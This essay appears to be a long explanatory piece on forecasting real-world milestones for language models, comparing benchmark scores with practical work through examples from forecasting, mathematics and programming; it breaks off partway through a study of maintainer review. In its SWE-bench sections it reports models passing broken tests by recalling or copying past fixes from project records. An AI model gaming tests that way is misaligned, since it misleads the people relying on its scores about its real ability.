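# Forecasting what language models will be able to do in the real world

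## What a qualitative milestone is, and why people want to forecast them

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, including answers to questions, essays and working code. Researchers compare these models mainly by their scores on standard tests, and some people try to forecast those scores. A smaller number try to forecast when a model will first complete a recognisable piece of real work, such as finishing a software project, organising an event, or writing a proof that a mathematics journal would publish. They describe the achievement, estimate the probability that a model will manage it by a given date, and later check whether one did.

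Ajeya Cotra (2023) argued in *Language models surprised us* that the field needed to get good at this second kind of forecast. Cotra, then a grantmaker, drafted the essay with the journalist Kelsey Piper in August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and five months after it released the stronger model GPT-4.

Cotra started from the observation that some forecasters were getting better at predicting test scores, while experts were still underestimating progress on real tasks. The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, whose 2021 forecasts were far too low, like nearly everyone else's, made new ones in mid-2022 for two difficult tests, MATH and MMLU. A year later, he reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both fairly close to the middle. On real tasks, though, experts surveyed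 in mid-2022 thought several things were still years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did them within months. Many researchers also told Cotra privately that GPT-4's programming and reasoning had surprised them, even though they had already seen the free version of ChatGPT.

This comparison is loose, because Steinhardt and the survey's respondents were different people answering different questions, and private remarks to a funder are weak evidence (Cotra herself called them "anecdata"). Still, the last group's mistake is hard to dismiss, because those researchers misjudged the next step even after trying the earlier system. A good forecast of a score only helps if someone can work out what abilities that score implies, and it seems nobody could do that in 2023.

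Participants in a late-2022 forecasting tournament had estimated that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100–180 million. Cotra expected a run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025, and she expected this spending to produce another leap in ability like the one of the previous eighteen months. She did not say which abilities would improve, but she asked machine-learning researchers to put on record their own forecasts of what systems would do "in the real world, not just on benchmarks", because massively underestimating near-term progress could be very risky.

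A day later, the computer engineer Wei Dai replied under a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking how anyone could do this. He wrote that people have no explicit understanding of many cognitive abilities and little hope of reaching one in time. That leaves human intuition, based on whatever information is available, such as how models have progressed so far and how hard the next step seems. He suggested looking for people whose past predictions show good intuitions, or making more use of prediction markets, where participants bet on outcomes.

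Wei Dai's question can be partly answered. People can forecast an event without a theory of what produces it, as bookmakers do with football matches. A forecast does need an outcome that people can recognise afterwards, and "organised the party" qualifies even if nobody can say what organising consists of. But bookmakers can base their odds on thousands of past matches, while there are no past cases of something a model has never done. The worry therefore still applies to the estimate itself, which forecasters must base on something else.

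Many people have since recorded forecasts, though mostly on other questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 413 people registered predictions for 2025. Five of that survey's eleven questions were about benchmark scores, and the rest were about the risk ratings OpenAI gives its models, company revenue and public concern about AI. None was about a particular piece of work. In January 2026 Cotra published ten forecasts about particular pieces of work, two each on playing video games, logistics, video making, game design and mathematics. She reviewed them in August in *hurtling through 2026* (2026), and several examples below come from her list.

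### The terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice tests for American graduate-school admission, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right.

A *qualitative milestone* is a described real-world achievement that a model either has or has not reached. Cotra's easier logistics milestone, for example, was organising a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. The model has to find a date that suits the guests of honour, write the invitation, keep track of replies, and order food, a cake and decorations on the right theme, all within the budget and the guests' dietary restrictions. The milestone is qualitative because there is no partial credit, even though it includes numbers such as the guest count and budget. A model that handles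 everything except the cake has not reached it.

Milestones of this size fall between benchmark scores and the larger targets that dominate public debate, such as artificial general intelligence. People will usually agree on whether a system has reached a milestone such as producing a cake, but they can argue for years about whether it is "generally intelligent" because no agreed test exists.

A bare language model only produces text, so it cannot order anything. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many steps towards a goal. For example, it can e-mail the guests, read the replies, and change the catering order when two more children accept. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions. Scaffolds matter to forecasters because a well-designed one can do part of the task itself. Cotra's easier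 video-game milestone therefore allowed only a generic scaffold, with no more help than the setup in *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a public experiment in which the model Claude plays a children's adventure game.

*Resolution* means deciding, after the fact, whether a forecast event happened, and the resolution criteria are the rules for that decision. For the tournament question about training costs, a panel of experts would decide if no authoritative source existed. Even careful questions can stay open for a long time. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 AI forecasts in 2019, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

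A *superforecaster* is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. That record doesn't guarantee accuracy on a new subject. Steinhardt's 2021 contest drew on superforecasters through the forecasting platform Hypermind, and they also guessed far too low on MATH and MMLU.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Cotra gave each of her five easier milestones about an 80% chance of being reached by the end of 2026, so if she is well calibrated, about four should be reached. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly four reached only 41% of the time, all five 33% of the time and three 20% of the time, assuming the milestones are independent. One person's list for one year can therefore reveal little about calibration beyond gross overconfidence.

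### The Brier score

Calibration alone is a poor measure of skill, since a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving the long-run average every time and never telling one event from another. The usual single measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between what the forecaster said and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

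Cotra gave 80% to a model solving the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Several systems got full marks in July, so that forecast contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to her score. She gave 20% to a model organising a wedding with a hundred guests. If no model does so by 31 December, that forecast contributes (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and her average over the two is 0.04. If one does, it contributes (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and her average rises to 0.34. Someone who answered 50% both times would get 0.25 whatever happened, so one confident miss is enough to give Cotra a worse score than theirs.

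Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but announces q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest (best) when q = p. A forecaster who believes 80% can expect a score of 0.16 by announcing 80% and 0.20 by announcing 100%.

The score barely distinguishes between forecasts of very unlikely events. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance gets a penalty of 0.0025, and one who gave it 0.5% gets 0.000025. Both penalties are too small to noticeably affect an average, even though the forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about an event that may matter more than everything else on the list combined.

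### Score, ability, use and effect

Many arguments about AI progress go wrong because people are discussing different things: a model's score on a test, an ability it would show under a good setup, a task someone has actually had it do, or a change in the economy. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the next.

A benchmark score reflects both the model and the conditions under which it was tested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of model capability, cautions that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the scaffold and the amount of computing the model may use while answering. It adds that these conditions often differ from those in real products.

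The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Whether a model can do a task may change with the conditions, which is why testers speak of *elicitation*, the effort they put into getting a model's best performance. One clean success establishes that a model can do a task, but many failures may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. The report notes that it is hard to show with confidence that a system cannot perform a task.

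The conditions include other people. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) treats the difficulty of a task and the difficulty of the organisation around it as separate dimensions, so progress on the first need not bring progress on the second. For example, a model could become much better at writing party invitations without becoming any better at getting an answer from a parent who never reads e-mail.

Whether anyone has had a model do a job is a factual question, but a model may be able to do a job that nobody has given it. In August 2026 Cotra thought every component was in place for an agent to plan a child's party from start to finish, yet she could find no documented case of it. She consulted two current models and got different answers. Fable's answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably had not happened. She leaned towards Sol's answer,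 but allowed that agents might manage it if someone put more work into the scaffold, and spent more on computing, than anybody wants to for a child's party. She marked the milestone "unclear". The wedding was easier to judge. People pay a great deal for wedding planning, so she reasoned that she would have heard if agents could do it alone. Inferring that agents can't do a job because nobody has them do it seems sound to me only in proportion to the reward for doing it, and the reward for planning a child's party is small.

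Effects on the economy depend on much besides the model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lays out the stages with an example of each: a method (language models), a product (a code editor with AI in it), early adoption (individuals making simple apps) and adaptation (extreme personalisation). He and his co-author Sayash Kapoor restate the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, saying that a long causal chain runs from gains in capability to effects on society, and that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy the systems. Radiology is the standard cautionary example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic in the United States now uses more than 250 AI models, primarily in radiology, and according to *Prospect* it has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.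 This is only one hospital, but the effect there was the opposite of the predicted one, despite heavy use of AI.

An economic forecast usually depends on other forecasts, such as what AI will be able to do and how much it will be used. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) examines Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate starts with a claim about ability, that language models could in principle take over about 20% of American work, measured by wages. It then adds a claim about use, that 23% of such work would be worth automating, a figure from research on computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of work. Acemoglu assumes a 30% saving in labour costs on that work. Since labour is about half the total cost, the total saving is 15%, equivalent to a productivity gain of 17.6%. Multiplying that gain by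 the 4.6% gives roughly 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better versions of present language models. But he objects to the 20% figure, because he expects systems to take on many tasks over ten years that current ones cannot do at all. If he is right, careful economics in the later steps will not correct the estimate.

### The order of the work

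A forecaster first has to word the milestone, which means choosing whether it describes what a model can do or what someone has used a model to do. "A model can organise a party" and "someone has had a model organise a party" are different forecasts, because the first could be true while the second is still false.

The forecaster then estimates the probability, which may be based on a measured trend, judgement, or both. One such trend is the growth of models' time horizons (the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes about half the time). At the deadline, someone applies the resolution criteria to decide the outcome, and the forecast can then be given a Brier score. The score is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill until it covers many forecasts.

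The last step is to use the result carefully. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026), Cotra judged that her January forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative, with ten months of the year left. By August she estimated that milestones across her list were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She did not automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes, such as AI systems taking over nearly all AI research. She had picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI systems too.

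## Why benchmark scores can misstate what a model does in practice

People who design benchmarks face the same selection problem that Cotra did. They need tasks they can grade quickly and consistently across models, and a lot of paid work can't be graded that way. Some of the resulting errors make models look better than they are in practice and others make them look worse, so a forecaster can't correct for them by always adjusting scores in the same direction.

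### What makes scores too high

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its model of that name, reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Both tests are suited to automatic grading, because a program can check whether an answer is correct or a break-in worked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra impressive but suspected that it would do best where people can verify the answers and have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He was guessing, on the day of the announcement and without early access to the model, but high scores on easily graded tests can't show that he was wrong about open-ended tasks.

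A measure that is easy to obtain can also be the wrong one. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which AI systems did well on the usual measures but disappointed in use. In one, a health programme's software used the cost of patients' care as a substitute for how much care they needed, and the programme enrolled too few Black patients. Many of the cases are old, and several, including this one, don't involve language models. They show that people keep choosing the wrong measure, but not how much this distorts scores today.

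A second problem is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. MMLU's questions and answers have been on the public web for years, so a model may have been trained on both. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They flagged the 13.8% for which the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They then had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions to be less direct, for example by identifying a person through an associated event instead of by name. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 54.5% on the indirect versions.

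If the models had known the material, the wording should hardly have mattered. But the seven-point drop is a rough figure. GPT-4o may have made some questions harder or garbled them, and its own score did not fall. The paper's breakdown by subject should cover the same answers, but it implies an average drop of 11.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 got 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual kind of memorisation, but a fault in the setup seems more likely. They also estimate that contamination adds about four points to MMLU scores, but they get this figure by multiplying accuracy, the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so they assume the size of the effect instead of measuring it. Contamination probably inflates MMLU scores, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

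A company can also raise a score without leaked questions by training its model on thousands of problems of the same type. Some of that training teaches a general skill, and the rest only helps with that benchmark. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The drop on reworded questions could come from this kind of practice as easily as from leaked questions. Outsiders can rarely separate the two causes, because they would need to know what the company trained on.

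A benchmark question usually comes with everything needed to answer it. A test of party planning would probably supply the guest list, the budget and everyone's allergies, whereas a parent has to find these out, and some guests don't reply. The clearest measured example in Mondal and Bhardwaj's collection comes from medicine. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases and raised false alarms on 18% of patients. The program is not a language model and the finding dates from 2021, so these numbers don't apply to current language models. But developers who have tested a language model only on prepared cases are in a similar position.

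### What makes scores too low

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games in which a model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules by playing. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a scaffold that discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings switched on, one that keeps the reasoning from move to move and one that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. Sol scored 38.3% with these settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The exact size of the gain is unclear, because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripling, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8. The two scores probably don't belong to the same comparison.

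François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the two settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for this benchmark and every customer could use them. He ruled out scaffolds built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This distinction seems right for forecasters too, because a general memory setting, unlike a hint about the puzzles, would also help with a real project.

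By September, ARC Prize was testing with two scaffolds (it calls them harnesses). It published results from both in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over as the model plays | notes that the model chooses to keep | its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed |
| Astra's score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of the run | about $26,000 | about $19,000 |

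TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. When Astra reached a solution in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and finished about 3.7 times faster. A likely explanation is that a model in the Standard harness has only its notes, so it has to work out again much of what it had already understood.

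Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different scaffolds. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so the model had improved greatly, but about 37 points of the reported gap came from the scaffold. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, but the higher score matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all. A forecaster who had seen only the 62.7% would have thought Astra could earn less than two-thirds of the marks, when it could earn nearly all of them with a different scaffold.

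Small testing budgets can also make scores understate what users can achieve. A published score often comes from one model answering each question once, but a real user can try again or switch to another model. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, running every model ten times on every question. Picking the most suitable model for each question would cut the error rate by 54% on average, compared with the best single model on each benchmark. Also picking the best of several attempts would bring the reduction to 82%.

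The 54% and 82% figures are upper limits. The first requires knowing in advance which model suits each question, and the second requires a judge who never makes a mistake and costs nothing. A mathematics problem with a known answer more or less has such a judge, but a party plan has to be judged by a parent, who won't read fifty of them. The percentages also sound larger than the changes in accuracy behind them. On one programming test, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.5%, which cuts errors by about 80%. Across all 16 benchmarks, choosing the right model for each question raised average accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%. It may also matter that most of the team works at Martian, a company that routes questions between models. The team did correct for the fact that picking the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones, which would otherwise have inflated some accuracy estimates by up to 8.7%.

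Faulty questions can also lower scores. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, so a forecaster who expects models to reach 98% will be wrong. Some benchmarks have many faulty questions. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and a filtered version kept only about 1,500 of the roughly 10,000 questions. A badly written question can also raise scores by giving away its own answer.

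### Construct validity and predictive validity

AI researchers have borrowed two terms from psychologists, who face similar problems when testing people. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Predictive validity* is how well a test score predicts performance on something outside the test. A measure can have predictive validity without construct validity. For example, a pupil's postcode may predict exam results fairly well without measuring any ability. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity (cited in Zhu, 2026, *One Capability or Many?*).

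In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested the predictive validity of four well-known common-sense benchmarks, including HellaSwag. They gave 23 openly available models these benchmarks, a repaired or reworded version of each, and eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. If the benchmarks measure common sense, models that do well on them should also do well on the other tasks.

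This was reliably true of only two tasks, one that involves tracking what a character mistakenly believes and one that involves judging whether a series of physical events is possible. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on another task by six places, and the top three on the two lists typically had about one model in common. Gevers and Daelemans also fitted a formula to five of the six model families and used it to predict the sixth. With the commonsense scores included, the formula explained 48% of the variation in accuracy on the false-belief task and 45% on the physical one. For sarcasm, its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

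The repaired benchmarks predicted no better than the originals, and the ranking of the models hardly changed for most of them. The exception was a reworded version of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The reworded version's ranking had a correlation of only 0.35 with the ranking on the false-belief task (1 would be perfect agreement), down from 0.88 for the original. Repairs can still help someone forecasting when a score will pass 90%, because removing wrong answers from a benchmark can raise every score without changing the order of the models.

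The study probably understates what the benchmarks can predict. One of the eight tasks had just 31 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about nine percentage points. That makes the ranking of models on this task too noisy for any benchmark to predict very well. The models were also fairly small, and some were old. But the eight tasks are themselves short language tests, much more like the benchmarks than a practical task such as organising something. If the benchmarks predict even these tasks unevenly, there is no reason to assume they predict less similar tasks better.

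In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models only recombine familiar word patterns, as the phrase "stochastic parrot" suggests. They described invented languages to four models, one of them in two modes, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each. The rules went against the habits of normal English, and the prompts contained no example outputs. One prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English and asked for an ordinary English story. These pairs typically made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories, but 57% when another prompt presented the same list as the building blocks of a new language. Both prompts contained the same letters, so GPT-4o was responding to what the instruction meant.

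The hardest task was a translation that required applying about 17 rules at once, and the correct output shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, reached a median similarity of 0.65 to the right answer, where 1 is identical, and was occasionally exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06. The other two models scored zero, including Llama-3-70B, which had scored 79.5% on MMLU. Zimmerman and colleagues think such contrasts probably mean that some benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are meant to measure.

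I think that is possible but unproven, since a pupil can pass a sound arithmetic test and still fail calculus. The successes are better evidence. The team searched several large collections of training text for parts of its prompts and answers, and found almost nothing relevant. So even these older models could follow rules they had probably never seen, and their scores elsewhere are unlikely to be pure recall. The team says it has not demonstrated reasoning.

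### What mathematics shows about reasoning

People want to extrapolate from reasoning more than from any other ability, because nearly every job needs some of it. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions. The results looked like strong evidence that language models could reason.

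Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the models' results at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad revealed surprisingly little that was new. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. He rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25, and the one they didn't solve at 50. But in May a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, and the year before, AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40. The 2025 exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, where new ability would have shown up. A different set of problems could have made the same models look much better or worse.

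Other models also came closer than the headlines suggested. The website MathArena tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, by having it write 32 solutions to each problem and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. In the best of four runs, it solved the problem rated 25 and got substantial partial credit on two others. A professor in Los Angeles claimed that the same model reached full gold-medal performance with only a scaffold added, which would mean the ability existed before anyone announced it, but nobody had independently checked his claim.

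The easiest problem for people was a geometric puzzle about lines covering points in a triangle. A person can see that one line must cover a whole side, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The models earned full marks, but their written solutions took paragraphs of algebra to get there, apparently because the models lack a person's feel for space. Someone who took those marks as evidence of spatial reasoning would have been wrong, and might have expected the models to be good at tasks like arranging furniture.

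Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. The models could submit only one solution to each problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. The proofs were written in ordinary language, so no program could check them automatically, but mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid. The essay suggests that this success could matter in other fields where experts know good work when they see it. That seems to me the best argument for generalising from the 2025 result, although few fields have experts who agree as much as mathematicians do.

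By the time several systems got full marks at the 2026 olympiad, attention was shifting to research. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem open since the 1970s, and in September it said that Astra was already contributing to long-standing open problems. These are a company's claims about its own products, but if they hold up, they are much better evidence than an olympiad medal, because an unsolved problem has no solution to leak and wasn't chosen to be solvable in an afternoon. A conjecture that specialists failed to prove for decades also very likely demands the creativity that Epoch AI found missing from the five solved olympiad problems.

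These successes are still in mathematics, though, where other people can check a proof line by line. Companies also have much more reason to announce the problems their models solve than to list the ones they don't, so the successes are weak evidence of how often a model would solve an open problem picked at random.

Sol, the model that OpenAI credits with the conjecture, scored only 7.8% on the puzzle games. OpenAI was "puzzled" by this, and showed one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With OpenAI's scaffold, Sol completed all six levels. Anyone who had concluded from the official score that Sol's mathematical reasoning did not transfer to games would have been only partly right. Much of the failure came from the setup, but even with its memory intact Sol scored below 40%.

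### Benchmarks built from paid work

GDPval tests models on tasks modelled on paid professional jobs, which are closer to ordinary work than mathematics problems are. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs a public leaderboard of models, gives the results as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A model's rating rises when a judge prefers its work to another model's. This makes open-ended work easier to grade, because the judge only has to decide which of two reports is better and doesn't need an official answer.

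An Elo rating is relative, so a model can top the list by producing better reports than its rivals, even if no client would accept any of them. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects, and its graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of a human's work. That is closer to a milestone, because one unusable part can make a whole project fail. A model could therefore rank very high on GDPval and still complete few projects on the Remote Labor Index, without either benchmark being wrong. This comparison can't be made for Astra because, according to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI published no GDPval result for it.

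Benchmarks of this kind may not measure anything that the older ones don't. Zhu examined this using a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which covered 421 configurations (a model at two reasoning settings counts as two) and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, represent professional work or the use of tools over many steps. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

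Zhu first tested whether the four economic benchmarks measured something of their own. The test used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. If the economic benchmarks did measure something distinct, they should have formed a separate factor, but by the rule Zhu had set in advance, they didn't. One general factor dominated, and even when Zhu split the data into three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

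In the second, predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor description explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, which suggests that the benchmarks contain some information that a single number loses. The two tests gave different results, and Zhu thinks this is partly because the structural test is stricter. With 96 configurations, a second factor would have needed an eigenvalue (a measure of its strength) of 1.57 to count, and the observed value was 0.91.

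The predictive result is fragile, however, because it reversed when Zhu switched to decision-tree methods, which fitted the data less well. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so whatever the average misses isn't specifically economic. Zhu also hid only one economic benchmark at a time and could use the other three to predict it, which is an easier test than hiding all four together.

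Zhu's figures also support the best argument that benchmark scores are informative despite these problems. Every pair of the twelve benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. If leaked questions, faulty answers or training for a particular test dominated the scores, each benchmark would be distorted in its own way and they would agree much less. The general factor must therefore contain real information about which models are more capable, which is the idea behind combined scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

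Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated in a primary school for a similar reason: older children have bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. With the date trend removed from every benchmark, the general factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that change is very uncertain, with a plausible range from a slight rise to a drop of 33 percentage points, but on the central estimate a strong general factor remains among models of the same age.

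A correlation between benchmarks can't reveal a flaw that they all share. If every test on a leaderboard supplies its own context and has results that are easy to grade, the scores will correlate whether or not the models can handle tasks that lack these features. A correlation also reflects only the order of the models. It can show that one model is probably better than another at planning parties, but not whether the better one can plan a party without leaving out something essential.

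## Programming: from passing tests to usable work

Programming is a good subject for comparing scores with real work because researchers have measured several steps in between. They have checked whether a model's code passes automated tests, whether a project's maintainers would accept it, whether programmers finish sooner with AI tools, and whether more software gets finished. The results mostly get less impressive at each step. But agents have also completed a few projects much larger than their scores would have led people to expect, so how far to trust a score depends on the kind of software someone wants.

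### Passing the tests

Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. Users report faults in messages called *issues*. Programmers submit fixes as *pull requests*, and each project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge them into the official code.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, consists of old issues from 12 such projects. A model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the issue was fixed, and has to write the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set failed on the old code and passed once a human had fixed it, so passing these tests suggests the model has solved the problem. The other set passed both before and after the human's fix, so a failure there means the model has broken something else. A fix counts only if it passes every test.

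Some of these tests were unfair. One issue reported that a function ignored a setting, but the hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers screened 1,699 of the tasks for faults like this. Three people looked at each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a serious problem. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones make up SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Part of that rise could be because the new set is easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

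The tasks are also small. The reviewers estimated that a programmer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45, so a score of 80% is mostly evidence about short repairs.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required an arbitrary detail. One test looks for a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the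 description. For example, one task described only one of the three issues that a human had fixed in the original pull request.

The 59.4% applies only to roughly the hardest quarter of the benchmark, and amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%. A model that solved everything except these would score 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* is now labeled "Flawed".

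Models passed some of the flawed tests, which led OpenAI to suspect contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, it recalled a required detail from the project's later release notes in its written reasoning. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of the original fixes, and Gemini needed only a task's identification number to do so.

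OpenAI advised other developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

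Some of the faults make tasks too easy to pass. The engineers most often blamed tests that cover too little of the requested feature and so accept incomplete solutions, a problem they found in 9.4% of all tasks. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

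The top score of 80.3% is suspicious. If the engineers are right that only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, the model must also have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. The tests for those tasks may have been weak, or the model may have remembered or copied the answers or guessed what the tests checked for. Other faulty tests rejected good solutions. These two kinds of error partly cancel out, and the total score doesn't show how large either is.

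### What maintainers would accept

A fix can pass every test and still be unwelcome, for example because nobody else can understand it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human review in a small study, *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model's code passed the original tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its pull requests and found that none could be merged as it stood.

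Four of the 15 had passed the tests. None of the four came with adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole job had taken a maintainer. That estimate is a guess and four is a tiny sample, but the agent seems to have done the main part of the work and left out much of the rest.

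METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison, this time with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest from September 2025, along with 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

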